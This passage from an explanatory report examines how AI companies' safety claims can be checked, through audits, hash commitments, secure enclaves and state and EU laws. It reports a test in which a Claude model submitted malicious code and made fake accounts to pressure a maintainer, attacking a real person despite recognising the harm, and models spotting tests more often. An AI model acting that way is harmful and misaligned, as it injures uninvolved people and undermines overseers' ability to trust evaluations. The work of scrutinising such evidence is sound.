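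Anthropic based its argument in that section on eight main claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, that the expected harm from the misalignment it knew about was low, and that severe misalignment it did not know about was very unlikely. Some of the others were about whether the company would catch a misaligned model in time. It listed as limitations that its models might have stronger covert abilities and recognise tests more often than it believed.

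METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). In its May review, METR had similarly accepted a conclusion but found the published evidence for it inadequate. Because the reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal report, they could judge whether the argument was coherent but had little chance of finding a fact that Anthropic had missed or left out.

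Anthropic handled uncertainty about misalignment differently from uncertainty about automated research. It thought the evidence could still support a rating of "very low" for misalignment, but published the less reassuring "low". For automated research, it thought it might have exceeded a factor of 2, but published the more reassuring answer. A company that always shaded its conclusions in its own favour would have kept the "very low" rating. But the higher misalignment rating still meant low risk, whereas exceeding the factor of 2 would have meant that Anthropic had passed a threshold it had set itself.

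### Two accounts of a test that went wrong

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran a test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute and Anthropic each published an account in October. Readers therefore have accounts from two organisations with evidence about the same event, which they lacked in the dispute over the factor of 2.

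The institute's and Anthropic's accounts agree on what the model did. The institute reported that its investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic wrote in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that the test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. These facts are awkward for both organisations, since the institute ran the test and Anthropic built the model. Each also had a reason to stress the other's part, so their agreement makes the basic story more credible than a single account would.

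They differ more in how they approach the model's behaviour. Anthropic judged it morally, calling it "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute ran experiments to find the cause. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often. When the institute asked separately about such an attack, the model often said it would be harmful.

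This result weakens, but doesn't rule out, the most reassuring explanation, that the model believed everything in the test was pretend. A model can read that a person is real and still doubt it. But not knowing right from wrong isn't enough to explain what the model did, because it could recognise the harm when asked and went ahead anyway.

Anthropic had been more forgiving of its models in a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude hacked uninvolved people. The company wrote that these were best understood as "a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but it later walked the letter back. Mowshowitz reproduced an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the letter in a list of the company's failings, and Amodei agreed that it could have been handled better. A wrong setting can explain how a model reached a real target,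 but the institute's replays examine what the model chose to do once it was there.

The institute also reported that newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario and more often said that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone cannot show whether Anthropic made the models better behaved or the models became better at noticing when someone is watching.

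## Proposals for audits and technical proofs

METR could compare the two wordings of Anthropic's "factor of 2" conclusion only because Anthropic let it read the private report. Several groups have proposed ways to make such checks routine and harder to refuse. Some want professional auditors to inspect companies, with access to their files, staff and computers. Others want to use cryptography and special chips to prove particular facts, such as which model a company tested, without revealing the model.

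### Four levels of audit

On January 15, 2026, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. According to Fortune (2026), it was founded on the idea that these companies should not be allowed to "grade their own homework". At the same time, Brundage and 47 co-authors published a paper on frontier AI auditing, which he defines in *The Launch of AVERI* as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", combined with an evaluation of the companies' systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep, secure access to non-public information for both tasks.

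Evaluating a company's claims against standards matters because the claims can be true but trivial. An auditor could easily confirm the statement "we thought about safety before deploying this system", but readers would learn nothing about how dangerous the system is.

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the higher levels auditors see more, take less on trust, and can be more confident in their conclusions. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

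| Level of assurance | Duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, its written reasoning, and some internal documents | Most of what the company states | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some of the model's inner workings, unredacted safety arguments, samples of training logs, and staff interviews | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
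| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, with authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections and short-notice visits by several independent teams | Almost nothing, though an entirely new method of evasion could still succeed | Several million dollars a year |

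An AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor might report repeating the company's own tests and confirming that it followed its release procedure. That auditor could catch careless work and cherry-picked results, but probably not a company that was lying. An AAL-3 audit should expose most concealment. AAL-4 is for situations where each side expects the other to cheat, such as a US-China agreement on AI safety. Its auditors would destroy sample chips to look for tampering and offer bounties to whistleblowers who reveal computing power the company has not accounted for.

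Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best. They set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, such as those that came within three months of the best system at some point in the past year. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time.

They counted METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits, and expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. METR's autumn study of the pace of Anthropic's research came close to AAL-2 in some ways, since it lasted eleven weeks and used staff interviews and internal data. But METR relied on Anthropic's own scores for unreleased models, whereas an AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the tests. Anthropic could also refuse METR's requests, which rules out AAL-3.

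An accurate audit of one product can still mislead people about the company, because its best-known model may have strong safeguards while a version for staff or contractors has none. An AAL-1 audit of Anthropic's public product in February 2026 could have found the biological filters working, although they were off on the feedback platforms. An AAL-2 auditor would have noticed only if those platforms were in the sample. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They also want an audit's conclusion to lapse when the company changes something important, such as a filter or the tools a model can use.

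### When the client pays the auditor

Financial auditors have long read companies' most sensitive records and given the public a conclusion it can use, but some have failed badly. Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen risked losing both fees if it upset Enron, and it was also checking arrangements it had helped design.

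After the scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Its inspectors still find some auditors who mechanically follow checklists and risk missing larger problems. Brundage would like a similar body for AI, with the power to fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. He also regards the first standard for AI evaluators, which AVERI's staff helped write, as an early "bronze standard" that needs a more demanding successor.

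Aviation shows the risk of letting companies check themselves. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. By then, the US regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing itself certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys of the Boeing employees who represented the regulator, 39% reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Anthropic's internal reviewers may be freer to speak, but they also work for the company whose product they are judging.

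Brundage and colleagues want to keep auditors from depending heavily on any one client. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. That limit is hard to apply in an industry with so few leading companies. Insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the whole industry could pay for audits instead. Insurers would be a good source of funding because they lose money when an auditor understates a risk. Brundage and colleagues do not choose between these funding models, but they call for progress towards one by the end of 2026.

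Changing who pays evaluators would not solve METR's problem, because a company could still end their access. AVERI also has ties to the industry. Brundage discloses that several current and former employees of leading AI companies have given it money, though no donor provides most of its funds. He also discloses that five companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have offered it free use of their models. AVERI wants to shape the standards that auditors apply to those companies, though it does not plan to become a regular auditor itself.

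### What companies will accept, and what METR wants them to share

The companies' own proposals are more modest. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members build advanced models. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work, not a replacement for it. Outsiders can confirm a company's results, apply their own methods, or supply expertise the company lacks. To confirm a result, they might repeat a test, examine its design, or check whether the company's conclusion follows from its evidence.

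Some of these checks would have helped in cases from 2026. The Frontier Model Forum notes that assessors who repeat tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical for safety, or close to a threshold. Anthropic's estimate of just under 2 was very close to a threshold. A review of methods before the company's staff survey could have caught the survey's crude answer options. The forum recommends doing such reviews early, while a company can still change the test.

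The forum also explains why outsiders often cannot repeat a test exactly. They need a nearly identical version of the model and full details of the procedure, which companies find hard to provide. Models also give different answers to the same question, and disclosing some methods would reveal trade secrets. These obstacles make tests hard to repeat, but they don't prevent outsiders from checking a company's reasoning or wording.

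A bigger weakness is that the forum supports outside assessment only "where appropriate", which in practice lets each company decide when that is. The forum suggests limited checks may be enough for a model far below a danger threshold. But the company's own tests usually determine how far below the threshold the model seems to be. If those tests are too weak, the company will underestimate the danger and conclude it needs less outside assessment.

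On June 27, 2025, METR posted a preliminary proposal, *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* According to an automated summary, PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR wanted companies to share more about how they train their models and what their internal models can do, even when they do not release those models. Some of this information would go only to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, so the danger of publishing a detail would no longer justify withholding it from everyone.

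METR recognised that disclosure could help competitors and discourage companies from looking for risks. If a company must share every alarming result, it can avoid embarrassment by running fewer tests. A disclosure rule would therefore work better alongside a list of tests that every company must run. METR has since published another proposal, on how to inform the public about the risk of losing control of AI.

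### Fixing a threshold before the test

Some disputes would be easier to settle if a company could prove when it had written something down. For example, OpenAI withheld biology thresholds from METR. With a hash commitment, OpenAI could have proved that it set them before seeing the results, without publishing them in advance.

A hash function is a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint. With SHA-256, a widely used version, the fingerprint is 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. A company could use it as follows:

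1. It writes a test plan that lists the tests, the number of attempts the model will have, and the scores that would count as crossing the threshold.
2. It adds a long random number to the file.
3. It calculates the file's fingerprint and publishes it, with the date, in a public log that it cannot alter.
4. It runs the tests.
5. It gives the file to an auditor or the public, who calculate the fingerprint again and compare it with the published one.

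If the company has raised a threshold from 60% to 70%, the fingerprints will not match. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing the plan. Without it, someone who knew the whole plan except one whole-number percentage could calculate the fingerprints of all 101 possible files and see which one matched.

This method takes almost no effort, but a company could cheat. It could run the tests in secret, choose a threshold just above the model's score, and only then publish the fingerprint. It could also publish the fingerprints of 20 plans, with thresholds from 5% to 100%, and later reveal only one that suited it. Readers would need to insist on one fingerprint for each named test, published before the company had a finished model to test. A vague plan would also defeat the purpose, because a company that promises to judge the results "holistically" can keep that promise whatever the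 results are.

### A private test on a private model

An outsider who tests a company's model normally has to reveal the test questions to the company, because the model runs on its computers. The questions may then end up in the training data of a later model, by accident or on purpose. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of the 31 models it examined. The company could instead give the tester a copy of the model's weights, but few would risk losing their most valuable asset.

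A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a sealed-off part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that this protects the data even if an attacker controls the computer's operating system.

At the factory, the manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip. The chip uses this number to sign messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When the enclave starts, it takes a fingerprint of each layer of software before running it. The chip then signs the list of fingerprints, and the signed list is called an attestation. The company and the tester each compare the list with the fingerprints of the software they agreed to run. If everything matches, the company sends its model and the tester sends the questions,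 both encrypted. The enclave runs the test, releases only the results both sides agreed to release, and shuts down.

The code for running a model may itself be secret, and a tester who cannot read it cannot rule out that it copies the test questions and sends them out. Trask and colleagues propose letting the company hide parts of its code as long as those parts use only functions from an approved list. The approved functions do ordinary calculations and cannot send data anywhere.

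In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first use of this approach on a company's confidential model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of a small Gemini model, which Trask and colleagues identify as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI used unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry group that builds benchmarks, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in Singapore. Google could not see the questions, and the testers could not see the model. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's institute had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

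The pilot showed that the method can work on a commercial model, but the protection had gaps. Google found it too hard to rebuild the model's software from public parts, so AVERI had to accept some code that it could not inspect and did not follow the approved list. Outsiders also could not build an exact copy of the enclave's operating system to check its fingerprint. Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and provided the service that verified the attestation. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from an untrustworthy cloud provider, so a tester who distrusted Google would have been much less reassured than if another company had run the cloud.

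Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, citing NVIDIA, which makes the chip. In their experience, legal agreements and code reviews now cause more delay than the hardware. Larger models will be harder to test because they have to run on many chips at once.

Enclaves can also have flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes one that would have let an attacker read protected messages while the attestation still looked valid. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, fixed it.

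### Proving which model answered

Even a perfectly conducted test is of little use to customers if they get a different version of the model from the one tested, as GPT-4's users did.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that links a test result to the model people later use. An enclave tests the model and publishes the result in a public log, together with fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions. Before answering a user, another enclave checks that it has loaded a model with the same fingerprint. Each answer comes with a signed statement that the user can compare with the log. In a dispute, the user could show a regulator which tested model had given a harmful answer.

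The researchers tested their method on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. The computation required is listed below, where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on an academic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
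| Graphics processor, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. At these speeds, 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the graphics processor. Most of the extra cost came from the slow processor; the enclave itself only about doubled the cost. Memory limits also forced the researchers to compress the model, which probably explains much of its lower accuracy. Schnabl and colleagues expected an enclave on a graphics processor to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use. The Google pilot used such a processor. If NVIDIA's figure holds in practice, cost is no longer a serious objection to testing small models this way.

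*AViD Workshop 2026*, a page about an event on AI verification, quotes Anthropic's commitment to work on the same problem by building a prototype of "provable inference". The company would sign a model's outputs to prove that they came from a specific set of weights.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, wants companies to apply such methods to system cards. In *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, Tang (2026) writes that outsiders cannot confirm that a company tested the same system it sells, or that a published transcript is complete. Under Tang's plan, a company would publish a fingerprint of each version of a model as part of its name, and run the system card's tests in an enclave that records the complete transcripts. The company would also deposit a copy of the model in escrow, to be opened on conditions fixed in advance, for example once public models had overtaken it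 on every risk the company tracks. After its release from escrow, researchers could repeat the tests and compare the answers with the record.

This plan works only if the model gives exactly the same answer each time it receives the same input. Models normally do not, but engineers can make them do so with special software. Outsiders also could not repeat the tests until the model was no longer among the most dangerous, and by then a false safety conclusion would have done most of its harm.

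To cover that period, Tang suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company would first publish a fingerprint of the model's weights. When the model answered a question, the company would turn the calculation into a long series of equations and produce a proof that weights with that fingerprint satisfied all of them. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights. Unlike an enclave, this method does not require trusting a chip's maker. But a large model does an enormous number of calculations for every word, and Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs as "orders of magnitude slower" than their approach. For now, zero-knowledge proofs are better suited to spot checks than to a full set of safety tests.

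### What these methods could have caught

These technical methods can show that a particular model gave particular answers to a particular test, but not that it was the right test or that the company published every result. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of failing a danger test each time a company runs it. If the company runs the test five times in an enclave, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, and the company could publish that pass with a valid proof without disclosing the failures.

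Companies have already picked results in this way on ordinary benchmarks. Trask and colleagues cite a study of a popular website that ranks AI models, which found that one leading company had privately tested 27 versions of a model on the site and published only the best result. An enclave could have certified that score without revealing the other 26. To prevent such selective reporting, a company would have to announce the number of runs in advance and record them all in a public log, and an auditor would have to check that it was not running more tests elsewhere.

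The mismatches and gaps found between 2023 and 2026 show how differently the two approaches work.

| Case | Technical proof | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders tested an early version of GPT-4 | Published fingerprints would have shown that the released version was different | AAL-2 auditors check that the tested model is the one in use |
| OpenAI did not show METR its biology thresholds | A fingerprint published beforehand could have proved later that they had not changed | An auditor could have read the original file |
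| Anthropic miscounted one answer in its survey of 16 employees | No help, because a proof cannot correct a misreading | METR missed it at first, but an AAL-2 auditor who checked the original answers could have found it |
| Anthropic's filters were off on its feedback platforms | The model's fingerprint would have been the same, but an attestation covering all the software could have shown that the filters were missing | AAL-3 auditors might have found it |
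| Anthropic's public and private wordings differed | A fingerprint could have proved what the private version contained, but only once someone revealed the text | An AAL-1 auditor could have found it by reading both versions |

The technical methods work best for disputes about facts that a computer can record, such as the version of a model or the date of a file. Most of the serious disagreements in 2026 were about judgement, so no proof could settle them. Examples include whether a survey of 16 people is enough evidence, and whether "not yet by a factor of 2" fairly summarises an estimate just below 2.

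The questions in a double-blind test stay hidden from the public as well as from the company, so readers can trust that the test took place but cannot judge how good it was. Cotra has argued that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgements that nobody else can examine. Enclaves could make test results more trustworthy without solving this problem. A partial solution is to publish some of the questions after a test and replace them with new ones.

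Auditors can assess questions of judgement, but only if the company gives them access and cannot easily dismiss them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors should assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors sometimes do. At AAL-3, they also want someone other than the company to pay the auditors, and an oversight body to receive the full, unredacted reports. These rules would have little effect under terms like those of METR's four-company pilot, which let companies withdraw without announcing it. An audit contract could prevent this by requiring the company to announce when it dismisses an auditor and letting the auditor publish the reasons.

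## Laws and official commitments, 2025 to 2028

Audits and technical proofs can do little if a company refuses to take part. Since September 2025, three American states have passed laws that limit companies' freedom to refuse, the European Union has gained the power to fine AI developers, and six companies have made new promises to the White House. How much any of these rules helps a reader depends on whether a company must publish its conclusions, whether those conclusions must be true, whether anyone outside the company may see the evidence, and what happens if the conclusions don't match it.

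California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6, 2026. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it goes significantly further than the other two laws by requiring an independent audit every year.

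AGORA's copy of the California law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share much of the same wording. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of the duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The main differences are as follows.

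| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Registration in 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Who receives confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
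| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### What companies must publish

Each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it sets danger thresholds, tests models against them and uses outside assessors. This makes a voluntary policy legally binding, which is why the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex. A company may still change its thresholds, as Anthropic did for biological weapons, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and give a reason.

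The laws also settle the dispute over late reports. They require a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the day it deploys the model. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, and there is no exception for "preview" or "experimental" models.

The laws require little detail. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and it can do this in a system card. None of the laws requires the company to publish how many attempts a model had, which version it tested, or what score would have changed its conclusion, so a report can comply and still omit most of what Reed and colleagues looked for. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims".

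SB 53's definition of deployment also excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it. Anthropic's contractors used its models to produce training data, so the company could argue that the platforms where its filters were off for eleven months never counted as deployment. A separate rule covers risks from a company's internal use of its models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of those risks. The summary is exempt from public-records requests. An earlier draft of the bill would have made these assessments public, and the California State Assembly lists the removal of that provision among the late changes.

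### When a safety statement breaks the law

All three laws forbid frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. The laws also forbid large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks.

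The ban exempts a statement only if it was made in good faith and was "reasonable under the circumstances", so a sincere but careless claim can still violate it. For example, Anthropic rated a biological risk "very low" in February 2026, and nothing suggests that the company doubted the rating when it published it. A prosecutor would have to argue that it was unreasonable to rely on the filters without checking that they were running everywhere, and that the difference between "very low" and "low" was material.

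In a case over the "factor of 2" sentence, a court would first have to decide whether a claim about the pace of research counted as a claim about either catastrophic risk or the company's framework. If it did, the word "misleading" would help the state, because a literally true sentence can still mislead by omission. Anthropic could reply that its best estimate was below 2.

California's lawmakers added the good-faith exception late, when they also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law. But the exception has a good purpose, because without it a company that corrected an honest mistake would give the state proof of a violation, and so might prefer not to look for mistakes.

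A commenter quoted in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a LessWrong discussion, objected that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Saying nothing in an interview or blog post is safer than saying something a lawyer might later call misleading. The duty to publish limits this problem for formal reports, but a company can also protect itself by being vague. In September, for example, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by a factor of "at least 1.5", which would be very hard to disprove.

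The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum to count as large, takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. The laws do not define what counts as one violation, so a court might treat a claim repeated in several documents as several violations. Even then, the bad publicity from a lawsuit and the documents a company would have to hand over would probably hurt it more than the fine.

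### Who may compare the report with the evidence

Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years. This may prove the most useful requirement for checking a conclusion, because the information will still exist if an investigator asks for it.

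*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, describes the thinking behind SB 53. The state trusts the companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims.

SB 53 relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports, but the law gives it no power to inspect a company, demand raw test results or order an outside test. Only the attorney general can sue, and usually needs some reason to suspect a violation first. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California will have to strengthen the network of people and organisations able to evaluate models, make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare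 for AI that fully automates AI research.

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths and injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm on a catastrophic scale, and a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might fit none of these. If so, its developer could leave the incident out of its reports to the state without breaking the law's incident-reporting rule.

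How California carries out the law will matter as much as the text. One choice the Carnegie report identifies is how detailed safety frameworks should be. It is possible to check whether a company followed a framework that names the tests and the scores, but a promise of "appropriate testing" is almost impossible to violate. Officials could also compare the confidential summaries they already receive with companies' public reports. That could reveal a difference like the one over the factor of 2, provided the company had kept its doubts in the summary.

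Few people have the expertise for this, and they move between the organizations involved. The Carnegie report discloses that, since working on it, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

New York gives its regulator more discretion. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and may consider requiring companies to report or publish more. A levy on large developers funds the office, so it will not depend on fees that any one company can withdraw. But the RAISE Act does not require audits, and companies' quarterly summaries of internal risk are exempt from public disclosure.

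### Illinois and the yearly audit

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive material on company premises and take no copies.

The law bans misleading statements in the same section that sets out the publication duties, and the auditor must report on compliance with that whole section. An auditor could therefore treat a public statement that misrepresents the private report as a breach. This is the only one of the three state laws that requires regular review by someone outside the company who could notice such a misrepresentation.

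The audit report must describe any material departures from the rules, assess the company's internal controls, and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also get the redacted copy. Officials would need some other legal power, such as a subpoena, to demand the redacted parts.

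The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the company chooses and pays its auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. The law doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. It also doesn't require the auditor to test a model, although even the lowest of Brundage's four Assurance Levels includes testing. An audit could confirm that a company had fully followed its framework without establishing whether the framework's tests were any good.

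A developer that skips the audit faces the same fines as one that misleads the public. The text sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the public may not see a report until well into 2028 or later.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The biggest legal action so far is California's investigation of OpenAI, which was prompted by an incident rather than a system card. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened the formal investigation after OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face. At the end of September 2026, he served the company with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry was complying with California law.

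California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16 (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). His office alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Scripps News describes part of the case as an accusation of deceptive safety claims (*California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026).

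Public nuisance law covers conduct that unreasonably endangers a community, and a state can use it without an AI-specific law. SB 53 expressly preserves such remedies, so its $1 million limit does not apply to what a company might have to pay under other laws.

The allegations still have to be tested in court, but the case has already shown that a government can use a subpoena to get internal messages and test records that a company would never put in a system card. The subpoena's weakness is that the state used it only after something had gone wrong.

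### The European Union's Code of Practice

European officials routinely see more of the evidence. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

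Under the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a company prepares a Safety and Security Model Report on each model capable of causing large-scale harm. It gives the report to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on the European market. The office's copy is unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report first.

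The company has to justify its decision that the risk is acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Reed and colleagues studied three reports and could not find in any of them which results would have changed the company's mind. Describing these conditions comes close to providing that information. The company's report also includes random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from the relevant tests, so officials can judge the scores for themselves.

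The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, with two exceptions. One exempts a model that is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, subject to conditions, including that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and has no known differences that would raise the risk. OpenAI used similar reasoning to justify publishing no report on GPT-4.1, but that model's improvement on GPT-4o would have made the Code's exception harder to use.

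The other exception applies when a company has searched early and failed to find qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. This is sensible in a field with few experts, but it could make the requirement easy to avoid, because the company runs the search and makes the initial decision about who is qualified. The company has to explain its use of the exception to the AI Office, which can disagree.

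Companies publish only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They may also remove sensitive commercial information. European readers may therefore learn no more than Californians, but they at least know that a regulator has the fuller report.

The European Commission can fine a company for giving it misleading information in reply to a formal request, among other grounds. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

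### The White House accord and its deadlines

The American federal government has relied on companies' promises. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with the White House with four commitments but no dates. The dates followed on December 3, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to do.

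By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" for an independent board committee to have met by then to review compliance.

The pledges are voluntary, and as Stan points out, there is no date by which the auditors must finish. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Oddly, companies will hire the auditors a month before the standards are due. That could help if companies ask the auditors to criticise the drafts, but an auditor could also agree to check a company against standards that nobody has written yet.

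Each company may set its own internal standards, so two companies could both pass their audits while taking very different precautions. The public would learn little from an auditor's approval unless the standards were published with it. The December terms improve on the July 2023 commitments, which did not specify who would audit anyone, by setting a deadline for hiring auditors. Unlike the Illinois law, however, they include no fine for a company that fails to hire one.

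### Plans for a standards body and a federal law

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a more permanent arrangement, an American-led standards body that would test advanced models. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers under government supervision. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that by September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body to test models before deployment.

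A shared body could give every company the same tests, which would make it much harder for a company to choose an easy test or leave out a bad result. FINRA is a useful model mainly because it can fine and expel its members. An AI body without those powers could only give advice, which companies could ignore.

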